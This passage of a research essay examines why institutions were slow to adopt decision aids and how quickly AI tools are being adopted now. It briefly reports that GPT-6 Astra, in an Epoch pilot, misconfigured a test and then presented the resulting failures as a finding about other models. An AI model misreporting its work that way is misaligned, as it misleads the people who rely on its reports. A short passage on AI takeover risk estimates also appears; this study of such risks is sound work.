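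Lenders had the simplest arrangement, because the firm that paid for a credit score also kept the savings. In companies with prediction markets, the managers who would have had to pay for them were sometimes the ones whose plans the market prices made look bad. Neither MYCIN nor the classified market had lasting funding.

Having a willing sponsor helps to predict whether an institution will adopt an aid, but not whether anyone will benefit. Sponsorship can also help a poor aid spread, as American subsidies for electronic records did with the first sepsis model.

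### Benefits that are hard to see

The most influential general theory of how new things spread comes from the communication scholar Everett Rogers. By the third edition of his book, Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, could draw on 2,297 empirical studies. He argued that the speed of adoption depends on how potential users perceive five attributes, which TheoryHub's *Diffusion of Innovations* defines. Three of the aids rate like this:

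| Attribute | Learned weather models | Ottawa ankle rules | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage: is it better than what it replaces? | yes, on most measures | yes, fewer X-rays | unknown at the time |
| Compatibility: does it fit users' values, experience and needs? | yes, same kind of output as before | mostly, doctors already examine the ankle | yes, same experts as a committee |
| Complexity: is it hard to understand or use? | hard to understand, easy to use | easy | easy |
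| Trialability: can people try it on a small scale? | yes, beside the old model | yes, on one patient | yes, in one study |
| Observability: can others see the results? | every day | partly | often not for decades |
| How it spread | in operation after 3 years | quickly in Canada and Britain, less elsewhere | in regular use 6 to 8 years after publication |

The ratings fit the quick adoption of learned weather models. They are less helpful in explaining why adoption of the ankle rules differed between Toronto and Chicago, because the rules were the same in both cities. Rogers could answer that his theory concerns perceptions, and American doctors did have the least favourable view of decision rules. But that answer does not explain why they saw the rules differently, which a theory of delay needs to do.

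Delphi spread quickly although nobody could check most of its forecasts, which contradicts the theory that visible results speed adoption. Visible results also hurt an aid that performs badly, so the daily comparisons that won over Britain's forecasters would have counted against the computer ten years earlier. Still, hidden benefits did discourage staff who needed evidence that an aid was worth the trouble, as with the readmission score at Duke.

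Rogers recognised limits to this research. He wrote that organisations' adoption decisions differ in important ways from individuals', and that researchers had paid more attention to adoption than to whether people then put the innovation into practice. His book also has sections on researchers' bias in favour of innovations and on overadoption, with the CT scanner as the example. The Canadian head rule was an attempt to restrain the use of CT scanners.

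### Status and blame

In several of the cases, people objected to aids that might replace their skills. Reginald Sutcliffe feared the loss of a satisfying profession, and managers in the intelligence agencies disliked a system that gave junior and senior analysts equal standing.

Professionals who felt threatened by a decision aid delayed its adoption mainly when they also controlled the decision to adopt it. Loan officers had as much to lose from credit scoring as Sutcliffe had from computers, but their employers bore the losses on bad loans and chose the method. Sutcliffe directed the research on computer forecasting, so the threat to professional status probably explains part of Britain's delay, along with poor computers.

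Fear of blame is harder to test as an explanation, but patients do seem to hold the use of a formula against a doctor. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research in which people preferred doctors who made medical decisions without consulting an algorithm. A doctor could therefore trust an aid and still have a reason to avoid it.

But an aid can also protect its user from blame. The ankle rules let a doctor point to a published standard when a patient who wasn't given an X-ray complains. Blame ranks low among the explanations because nobody in these cases tested its effect. A study comparing hospitals under different liability laws could move it up.

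### Laws that forbade or protected an aid

Legal uncertainty held back public prediction markets for about three decades, one of the longest delays among the cases, but it does not explain why institutions failed to use the forecasts. Google's first internal market used play money and the intelligence agencies ran theirs on their own network, yet neither lasted.

Legal protection came too late to explain why lenders started using credit scores. Official secrecy about Delphi is the clearest case of a government rule keeping institutions from using an aid they might otherwise have adopted.

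### Experiments on distrust of algorithms

Many writers attribute all these delays to people's distrust of algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues, who named this "algorithm aversion", ran five experiments with about 2,400 participants. In the first, 361 people at an American business school acted as admissions officers and predicted how well students on its MBA course had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Before making ten predictions for money, some participants practised on 15 students, some saw the model's results for 15 students, some did both, and some did neither. Then they chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus.

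People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on this kind of task, and nearly twice as large when ranking American states by airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, although 83% of those who saw both sets of results had seen it do better than the human. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing people make larger mistakes did not consistently reduce confidence in people.

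The same researchers, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, then looked for a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). They asked 288 people to predict students' results on a mathematics test and truthfully told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

| What participants could do with the model's predictions | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| Change 10 of the 20 by any amount | 73% |
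| Adjust all 20 by up to 10 points | 76% |

People who could alter a model's predictions earned more than those who could not, because more of them used the model. Those who could adjust every prediction by up to 10 points changed them by 4.7 points on average. In a later experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment did not affect how many people chose the model, and over repeated predictions, people did better with limited adjustments than with unlimited ones.

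Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite of aversion. They asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice, and let them revise it. They measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. Researchers who study judgement predicted the results of a similar experiment and expected people to rely less on the algorithm.

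Logg and colleagues also reused the airline task from the aversion experiments. When participants had no record of past performance, 88% chose the algorithm over another person's estimate and 66% chose it over their own. This is consistent with the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants also had more confidence in the model before they saw it make mistakes. Much of what looks like distrust of algorithms may come from people's high opinion of their own judgement.

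Logg and colleagues found that experts used advice less than laypeople did. They gave forecasting questions to 301 ordinary participants and 70 American national security professionals. The professionals heavily discounted advice whether it came from an algorithm or other people, and when it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the ordinary participants'.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a meta-analysis of 440 results from 76,142 people, found that consumers responded to AI about a fifth of a standard deviation less favourably than to humans (average d = −0.21). If we picked one person dealing with AI and one dealing with a human at random, the one dealing with the human would respond more favourably about 56 times in 100. The effect was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years.

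*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) combined 442 results from 82,078 people and found that they preferred AI (d = 0.27) for tasks where they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for a personal approach, and preferred humans (d = −0.50) otherwise. Many people would want a personal approach to parole and medical decisions but not to weather forecasting, which is consistent with the greater resistance in parole and medicine. But weather models also had the best scores, so the pattern could have another cause.

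### From the laboratory to the institution

These experiments explain less about adoption than the examples in the papers suggest. Participants chose for themselves whether to use an aid, within an hour and with a few dollars at stake. In most of the eight cases, a director, a lender or a health service decided whether to adopt the aid, and the people who might have distrusted it were the decision-maker's employees.

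Giving users control over an aid's output worked as a remedy in the laboratory, but most users in these cases already had that control. Nearly every aid in the table is advisory, so users could change or ignore its output. If lack of control had been the main obstacle, the ankle rules would have spread as easily in the United States as in Canada, and analysts would have cited the classified market.

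British weather forecasters saw the computer's mistakes every day and came to accept it, the opposite of how participants in the aversion experiments responded to errors. One explanation is time, since people can learn much more about a model's average accuracy from a few years of daily charts than from 15 predictions in one sitting. Changes of staff may also have contributed. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that a large enough advantage must eventually win people over, though a model with half the human error did not do so in their experiments.

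Professionals sometimes ignore good advice because they lack an incentive to follow it. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a review that lists a lack of incentives among five causes of algorithm aversion, and this cause appears throughout the cases. People interviewed about the intelligence agencies' projects mentioned bureaucratic problems far more often than distrust.

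Distrust probably matters more after an institution has adopted an aid, when individuals such as judges and hurricane forecasters decide case by case whether to follow it. The experiments on adjustment suggest that an institution could let staff alter a forecast slightly and keep most of its accuracy. Institutions have to weigh the accuracy lost when staff overrule a model against what the staff know or value that the model leaves out.

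### How much eight cases can establish

Eight cases are too few to estimate how much each cause contributes on average. Seven explanations, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them. The cases also leave out forgotten aids, so we cannot tell how often a sponsor backed a method that failed.

The cases are also not fully independent. Yang notes that three of the senior figures who started ECMWF had begun their careers on Rossby's project in Stockholm. The Good Judgment Project and the classified market had the same funder, and several of the prediction markets drew on Robin Hanson's ideas.

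The cases can still rule out some explanations. One clear counterexample can show that a condition is not necessary, and the ankle rules show that even a cheap, simple and proven aid can spread unevenly. These conclusions depend on the dates being right, and several of the dates are uncertain.

Comparisons within a case support stronger conclusions than comparisons between cases, because more stays the same between the two sides. The randomised Canadian trials of the neck and head rules provide the strongest evidence. The same programme for introducing the rules worked for one and not the other, so a good programme is not enough on its own. The comparison of hospitals that could and could not receive subsidies for electronic records is the next strongest. The Swedish comparison is weaker because the air force and the civilian service needed forecasts of different things.

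### What sped adoption

Computer weather forecasting, learned weather models and lending all had frequent scoring, with results arriving within days or months. This was not enough by itself. Company markets and the classified market also had quick, reliable scores, but nobody who saw those scores both benefited from better forecasts and had the money to keep the system going.

The most common driver in these cases is a sponsor with an urgent need, such as the Swedish air force, the American military services or the lenders. The effect can fade with the need, as it did at Duke when the threat of penalties became less pressing.

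Mandates and payments, which acted on many institutions at once, were the fastest ways to spread an aid, and they worked whether or not the aid was good. They spread a single early warning score in England, credit scores among American mortgage lenders and electronic records in American hospitals.

Some decision aids also had companies selling them. Fair Isaac promoted credit scores, and Epic promoted its sepsis model. The Institute for the Future played a similar role for Delphi, but parole tables had no such seller.

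New leaders speed up adoption less than Mason's case suggests. He brought forward the British launch of routine numerical weather forecasts by at most a year, after trials had already gone well. In Sweden, the civilian weather service's new leadership took years to start routine numerical forecasts.

Some drivers appear in only one case. A prison scandal led Illinois to commission its parole score, a free archive of weather data helped technology companies build forecasting models, and a military exercise gave Sweden its trial under working conditions. Any of these might work again elsewhere, but a single success is not enough to tell a cause from good timing.

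## How quickly institutions are taking up AI tools

Surveys from the end of 2025 put AI adoption in the United States at 18%, 41% and 78%. The figures differ mostly because the researchers counted different things, and none of the surveys measured how often AI affected a decision.

"AI adoption" can mean three things. Staff may use a chatbot for their own work, with or without their employer's knowledge, as when a caseworker in a welfare benefits office tidies up a letter. An organisation may buy or make an AI system and give it a job, such as sorting the office's incoming applications. Or AI output may shape or settle decisions, as when the software's score affects who gets money. Only this third kind counts as routine use of a decision aid.

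### Staff who use chatbots

American workers took up generative AI (chatbots and other tools that produce text or images) quickly. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three surveys for the Federal Reserve. In the survey of individuals, 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. About 35% of the workforce had used it in the previous week, but only 12% had used it daily.

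*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at American, British, German and Australian firms. More than two thirds regularly used AI, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

### Firms that build AI into their work

The longest data series on firms' use of AI comes from the US Census Bureau, which sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In late 2025 about one in ten replied. The bureau asks whether they used AI in the last two weeks, but it has changed the rest of the question twice (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

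| Period | Wording | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to November 2025 | AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7%, rising to about 10% |
| November 2025 to early October 2026 | AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% |
| From 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

The early figures come from Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, and the later ones from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied. The first change in the question's wording nearly doubled the measured rate within weeks, so joining the two series shows a boom that did not happen. The second change followed an executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence", and the new question explains the name. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They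 Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of firms then said they did not know whether they used it. The figure had been 10% to 11% at the end of 2025, but nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise.

The middle row is the best guide to speed because the wording stayed the same for 46 weeks. If every firm eventually uses AI, the curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn gives a speed b of about 0.50, almost the same as for hybrid corn in Alabama. At that pace, the share of firms using AI would take nearly nine years to rise from 10% to 90%, and would reach half by the end of 2028. This is a rough projection from two points and an assumed ceiling, and it counts a firm as an adopter however little it uses AI.

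Large firms are much more likely to use AI. Among those with 250 or more employees, about 30% used it in February 2026 and 41% in October. They make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers, so a survey that weights firms by number of employees gives a higher figure. The 78% at the start of this section is weighted this way. It comes from a November 2025 survey of executives and estimates the share of the workforce at firms that have adopted AI.

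Allen thinks differences in samples and weighting are the main reason 78% is so far above the Census Bureau's 18%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that weighting explains most of the gap. Weighting the Census answers by employment raised the figure only to 32%, which closes about a quarter of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from who answered and how they understood the question. Allen notes that executives may know more about their firms' AI use than other respondents, but may also feel pressure to report some.

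In the last survey before the second rewording, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. But the question covers any business function, so a clinic that uses AI only for billing counts the same as one that uses it for diagnosis.

So far AI has had small effects on firms. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three.

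### American federal agencies

The US government requires most of its agencies to list their uses of AI. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, published by the Brookings Institution in April 2026, analyses the lists for 2023 to 2025. It also draws on federal job advertisements, White House budget office memoranda, public comments on AI regulation, and interviews with current and former technologists across eight agencies.

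Agencies listed 710 AI uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025. The number of agencies reporting rose from 21 to 41, and the average number of uses per agency rose from about 34 to 88. Five large agencies accounted for more than half of all uses in each year from 2023 to 2025. Agencies with at least 15,000 employees accounted for 69% of uses in 2024 and 76% in 2025, while the 11 small agencies that reported listed 60 uses in total.

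The lists are a poor measure of how much agencies rely on AI. Clearer instructions from the budget office probably account for some of the growth. Some agencies listed ordinary statistical software and others did not. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies do not have to report. Where agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60% of the uses were in the pilot stage or earlier, so they were not yet in routine use.

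Brookings found several bottlenecks:

- **Staff.** The government has advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs since 2016, and fewer than 3% of the advertisements mentioned AI skills. Cuts to the federal workforce in 2025 may then have removed some of the newest specialists, who were the easiest to dismiss.
- **Caution.** Several technologists who had expanded a pilot said that it mattered to have a supervisor who gave them explicit room to experiment.
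- **Money.** Budgeting starts a year and a half before the financial year, so agencies have to guess what AI will be able to do and what it will cost.
- **Rules.** Security approvals assume software that rarely changes. Getting permission to survey users about a tool can take six to nine months.
- **Public distrust.** About half of Americans say they are more concerned than excited about the growing role of AI.

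Most of these obstacles are missing complements or sponsors, which also explained much of the delay in the older cases. Budgeting is a greater problem for AI than it was for the Meteorological Office's computers, because an AI system may be out of date before an agency has paid for it. The interviews show which obstacles technologists notice, but not how much delay each one causes.

### When AI output affects a decision

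The federal lists also come closest to counting uses in which AI influences or determines decisions. In 2024 the Biden administration required agencies to flag systems affecting people's rights or safety if the output would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. The Trump administration replaced this with "high-impact" uses, in which the output is "the principal basis" for the outcome. Agencies flagged 351 uses (16.5% of those listed) under the first rule and 445 (12.3%) under the second.

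Many advisory systems meet the first definition but not the second. Agencies removed the flag from 32 uses between the two years, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. In more than half of the cases, they explained that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement left such uses out under the new test, while Customs and Border Protection counted them. A score that officers may overrule but almost never do could therefore go uncounted, even though it determines the decision in practice.

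Agencies are supposed to report how they tested and monitor their high-impact systems, but more than 85% of such systems already in use lacked some of the required information. As examples of what can go wrong, Brookings points to automated systems in the Netherlands and Australia that caused serious financial and psychological harm. The Dutch failure, which involved childcare benefits, helped bring down the government.

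People may not consult a system after their organisation installs it. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) distinguishes organisational adoption, which is an organisation's purchase of a tool, from decision-maker adoption, which is a professional's voluntary and consistent use of it. Reliance is the rate at which people replace their first judgement with the AI's. The readmission score at Duke had organisational adoption but gradually lost decision-maker adoption.

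They interviewed 16 Americans, six in medicine, four in journalism, four in public health and welfare, and two in law. Four factors affected whether a professional chose to consult AI:

1. **Background.** Experienced professionals trusted their own judgement, and some preferred tools that support them to tools that replace them.
2. **Views of the model.** People worried about invented facts and unexplained answers. A defence lawyer said that an expert witness can be cross-examined but a risk score cannot. Several people preferred chatbots to tools that give a single recommendation, because they could ask a chatbot questions.
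3. **Consequences for themselves.** Doctors did not know who would be liable for an AI's mistake, and one resented being told what to do by a system that left the liability with the doctor. Extra work also put people off.
4. **Consequences for others.** Professionals thought about their employers' interests and about possible harm to patients, clients or the public.

The clearest contrast was that journalists, lawyers and public health staff used AI to search and organise documents, while doctors rarely used it on patients' records. Yu and Talwalkar say this is because doctors face greater liability, already have risk scores that have been tested, and doubt that the tools are safe. People adopt AI more readily when its mistakes are easy to spot. One public health worker was happy to ask AI for spreadsheet formulas because a wrong one doesn't work.

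The researchers also report that lawyers did not use AI to adapt messages for different audiences, but this is weak evidence because only two people in the study were from law. The researchers found many participants through articles they had published about AI, and five of the 16 were mainly researchers, so the group was probably more interested in AI than most professionals are. The interviews are better evidence of what people consider than of how often each factor is decisive.

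### Will institutions take decades?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the speed of human and organisational change limits how fast AI can spread. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to use those products. A new model may appear within months, but a firm still has to learn where it fails, train staff and reorganise work around it. They expect caution and regulation to slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. As a precedent, they cite the decades factories took to benefit from electric motors.

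The best argument against expecting similar lags with AI is the record speed at which individuals have taken it up. The share of American workers using generative AI rose by ten percentage points in a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology fell. Workers can also start using a chatbot before their employers reorganise anything.

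The evidence on institutions so far mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Executives spend little time with AI, most firms report no effect, and many government uses are pilots. Individual use shortens the delay only for work that one person controls. A caseworker can draft a letter with a chatbot without asking anyone, but cannot change the rules for deciding claims.

AI may not take decades to spread through firms. At the pace electric motors spread through American factories between 1900 and 1919, going from 10% to 90% takes almost 30 years, while the Census figures imply about nine years for AI. The comparison favors AI, because the factory figures measure how much power motors supplied, whereas a firm may report using AI if a single employee uses a chatbot. Firms' plans do not point to a sudden jump. According to TechInformed's summary of a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper,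 just over 20% of firms at the end of 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

### Have the tools reached parity?

Slow adoption is a failure only if the tools are good enough. AI systems have matched human performance in some kinds of forecasting, but much institutional work depends on judgement, and its results can't be scored quickly.

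The research group Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

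*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round in November with newer models. None of the six, which included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard.

Models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. In one first-round pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra mistakenly set the limit on other models' output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled a manager who relied on the report.

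Epoch's standard is stricter than parity, because managers also send back plenty of work by competent employees, and a draft that needs revision is not necessarily worse than a person's first attempt. The test covers one small organisation, and it measures finished work rather than advice to someone who will make the decision. The business professor Ethan Mollick is more favourable. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he thinks the model is close to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, although he also finds areas where it falls well behind. Epoch's graded test is better evidence on parity than Mollick's view, which rests on his own use of the model. For judgement-heavy work, much of the present delay is therefore still readiness lag.

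Epoch's own practice shows how short the remaining lag can be. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. By the time it published the first results, it was already using AI for part of that step in its daily work. The people who scored the model were also the people whose time it would save, and they didn't need anyone else's permission to use it.

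## Ways to shorten the lag for AI tools, and their risks

A small organisation like Epoch can adopt an AI tool as soon as it is good enough. Most institutions can't, and how much that matters depends on how much time they have.

### How much time institutions have

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who invented a standard way of training AI models on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a series of lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the American military. He puts the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He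 also sees a 1 in 3 chance that, if nobody slows down, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*, podcast interview). The two figures are compatible, since a system that could seize power might not try.

Some of the evidence for such short forecasts comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found capabilities improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers, so outsiders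 can't check the estimate. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect the change to take decades because organisations learn slowly. Slow institutions would then have plenty of time, because their slowness would delay the change itself. In Christiano's view, their slowness doesn't give them this time, because the fast progress happens inside AI companies, which don't have to wait for a ministry or a hospital.

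If three years remain, an institution that takes as long as ECMWF took to go from parity to daily operation (16 to 26 months) would get 10 to 20 months of use. One that takes seven years, the upper estimate for the ankle rules in Canada and Britain, would get none.

### What a fixed lag costs

The same delay costs more when AI improves faster. If AI ability doubles every d months, and an institution always uses tools that are L months old, then its tools are behind the best ones by a factor of

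2^(L/d)

METR measures ability by what it calls a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which a model succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled every 196 days, according to METR (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for METR's plot before its update in November 2026, and reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. These are the factors for both speeds:

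| Lag | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1 year | 3.6 | 8 |
| 2 years | 13 | 64 |
| 3 years | 48 | 512 |

If the length of tasks that the best AI models can do doubles every four months, an office that is always a year behind will have a model that can do two-hour tasks when the best models can do 16-hour ones. A year later, the office's model will be able to do 16-hour tasks and the best models 128-hour ones. The ratio is still 8, but the gap has grown from 14 hours to 112. If progress speeds up, the ratio grows too. Halving the doubling time to two months would square it, to 64. Vaintrob (2025) used similar reasoning in *The AI Adoption Gap* to predict that the American government would fall further and further behind private companies.

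The doubling time is fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and it never changed by as much as 10%. A 10% error would change the one-year factor from 8 to between 6.6 and 10. The time horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

The meaning of a factor of 8 is less clear. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps. The tasks are also mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear answers. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026),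 added longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that in one of the new tests, models designed evaluations for METR's own researchers, who considered none of them useful.

The quality of a tool's advice can also fall behind much more slowly than the length of the tasks it can do. The best AI forecaster of 2025 had about a quarter more error on ForecastBench than the superforecasters, whom AI has since matched. An agency still using it would lose some meaningful accuracy, but the gap would be far smaller than a factor of 8. The formula is a better guide for tools that do long pieces of work, such as writing software or reading through a case file.

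The lag also applies every time an institution replaces a tool, as it did for the hospitals that kept the first Epic sepsis model.

### Speeding up chosen tools

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt and published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes speeding up AI tools that would help people cope with AI. These tools would improve judgement (AI forecasters, fact-checkers), help groups reach agreements (automated negotiators, treaty monitors) or deal with particular dangers (software that screens for pandemic viruses, automated research on AI safety).

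They suggest four ways to bring a tool forward:

1. **Data and evaluation.** Collect examples of the work, such as a file of known mistakes for a tool that is meant to prevent them. Build benchmarks, which give developers a target and let models learn from automatic feedback.
2. **Scaffolding.** Write software around an existing model so that it does one job better. This can be worth doing even if the next model makes the software obsolete.
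3. **Computing power.** Persuade AI companies and governments to reserve some of it for the tool. This will matter more as AI does more of the research.
4. **Barriers outside AI.** Improve the interface, earn a reputation people trust, add complements such as privacy protection, and prepare institutions to adopt the tool quickly.

Work on data, scaffolding and computing power shortens the readiness lag. Only work on barriers outside AI shortens the institutional lag.

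Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt claim only modest gains from efforts to speed up AI tools, because they expect the market to build most valuable tools soon after these become possible. They find it hard to imagine anyone bringing a tool forward by decades. For profitable or fashionable tools, the gain might be only weeks or a few months. For tools that are less profitable, harder to imagine or held up by some other obstacle, it might be many months or even years. They offer no past cases to support these guesses.

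A few months could still be valuable if time is short. With three years left and a lag of 26 months, saving six months would lengthen the period of use from 10 months to 16. With thirty years left, the same saving would lengthen it by less than 2%. The order in which tools arrive also matters. Software that screens for dangerous viruses does more good if it comes before AI that can help someone make them.

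They wanted about 30% of the people who work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, to focus on such tools. One reader thought 5% was closer to the right share, because politicians and companies already want better forecasts and negotiating tools, and firms will build them anyway. Forecasting has so far supported the reader's view, since commercial developers brought AI forecasters level with superforecasters in 2026. But the market has done much less to get governments to use forecasts, so the case for working on institutions is stronger than the case for working on forecasting models.

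### The design sketches

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (February 2026) describes 19 tools that near-term AI could power, including labels that show where a claim came from, automatic briefings before a decision, and neutral systems that use each side's confidential information to search for a deal. One article in the series, *Design sketches* (2026), covers three tools that are similar to past decision aids.

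The first is a forecaster that anyone can use like a search engine. A user might ask how good British AI will be in two years. The program would turn this into several questions precise enough to score, find out how often similar things have happened, and search for other evidence. It would then return probabilities, with a note on how the scored questions might differ from what the user meant.

The second tool would automate scenario planning. A user describes a situation and a possible response. The program then simulates the situation hundreds of times, with AI models playing each government or company and another acting as referee, and reports which outcomes were common and where a small change would have changed the outcome. The third tool would read a news story and suggest what the people in it might be trying to achieve, with evidence for each possibility.

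The forecasting tool can build a track record because its forecasts can be checked against what happens. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and a bias in the referee would affect every run. Delphi spread quickly despite the same weakness, and automated scenarios could too, since they would cost little and leave officials free to ignore them.

Forethought expects the main users to be governments, companies and other organisations. It points out that a tool must serve the interests of a particular person or group inside the organisation who will stake their reputation on it. Company prediction markets seem to have lacked such backers.

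### Old drivers and new tools

The table lists six possible ways to speed adoption. Five helped, or may have helped, in at least one of the eight cases. None of the cases tested the sixth, clearing procurement in advance, but the table includes it because federal agencies now have trouble buying AI.

| Driver | What it could mean for an AI tool | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
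|---|---|---|---|
| Public scoring | Publish results on many dated questions | Writing and scoring the questions | Waiting for the events |
| Parallel running | Score the tool and the staff on the same cases | Replaying old cases | Live trials |
| Sponsor with an urgent need | Give one office both the budget and the benefit | Very little | Finding the office |
| Procurement cleared in advance | Approve a test that any model can take | Drafting and checking documents | Approvals and budgets |
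| Legal protection for users | Protect people who use a tested tool with care | Very little | Legislation and court cases |
| Fit with existing work | Show the output where staff already look | Building the software | Training and habit |

AI can shorten the time needed to compare a forecasting tool with an office's staff. Suppose the tool's Brier score is better than the staff's by 0.02 on average, and the difference on any one question typically varies by 0.2 around that average. The uncertainty in the average over n questions is about 0.2/√n, so it takes 400 questions to bring it down to 0.01, half the size of the advantage. An office that scores ten questions a month would need more than three years. AI can write 400 questions in an afternoon about events due within a month, and forty analysts could answer ten each. This saves less time if many of the questions depend on the same event,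 as Senate races do, and questions that settle in a month may not be the ones a minister cares about.

**Parallel running.** A hospital can run a new model over last year's records in days, which would have exposed the first Epic sepsis model's flaws before anyone switched it on. This test can mislead with language models, because their training data may include what happened next. Forethought suggests using models whose training data stop at a fixed date. Replaying old cases also can't show how staff will react to the tool. That requires a live trial, which takes as long as the cases do.

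**Sponsors.** AI can make a tool cheaper, but it can't make anyone want it, so the tool still needs a sponsor. Vaintrob suggests starting with particular American agencies, such as those that handle export controls, cyber defence and treaties, and helping each one define success. Reserving computing power for a tool also requires a sponsor inside an AI company or a government.

**Procurement.** With a doubling time of four months, the year and a half that American agencies wait for a budget puts them behind by a factor of about 23. Vaintrob recommends standard contracts, a faster route for systems that an agency has already vetted, and letting agencies reuse each other's approvals. An agency could also approve a test instead of a product, then use any model that passes. It would have to repeat the test for every new version and keep the questions secret, or suppliers would train their models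 on them. AI agents could draft tenders and estimate costs from earlier bids, but they can't shorten the period in which a losing bidder may object.

**Legal protection.** A rule like the American one on age in credit scores could protect doctors who follow an AI tool that has passed a set test. It would also have to protect doctors who overrule the tool and record why. Otherwise, doctors may be afraid to overrule it, and its advice would become binding in practice.

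AI can probably help most with fitting a tool into an office's work, because a language model can write much of the software that connects it to the office's records. But easy installation can tempt institutions to skip testing, as many hospitals did with sepsis software.

### Haste in a crisis, and capture

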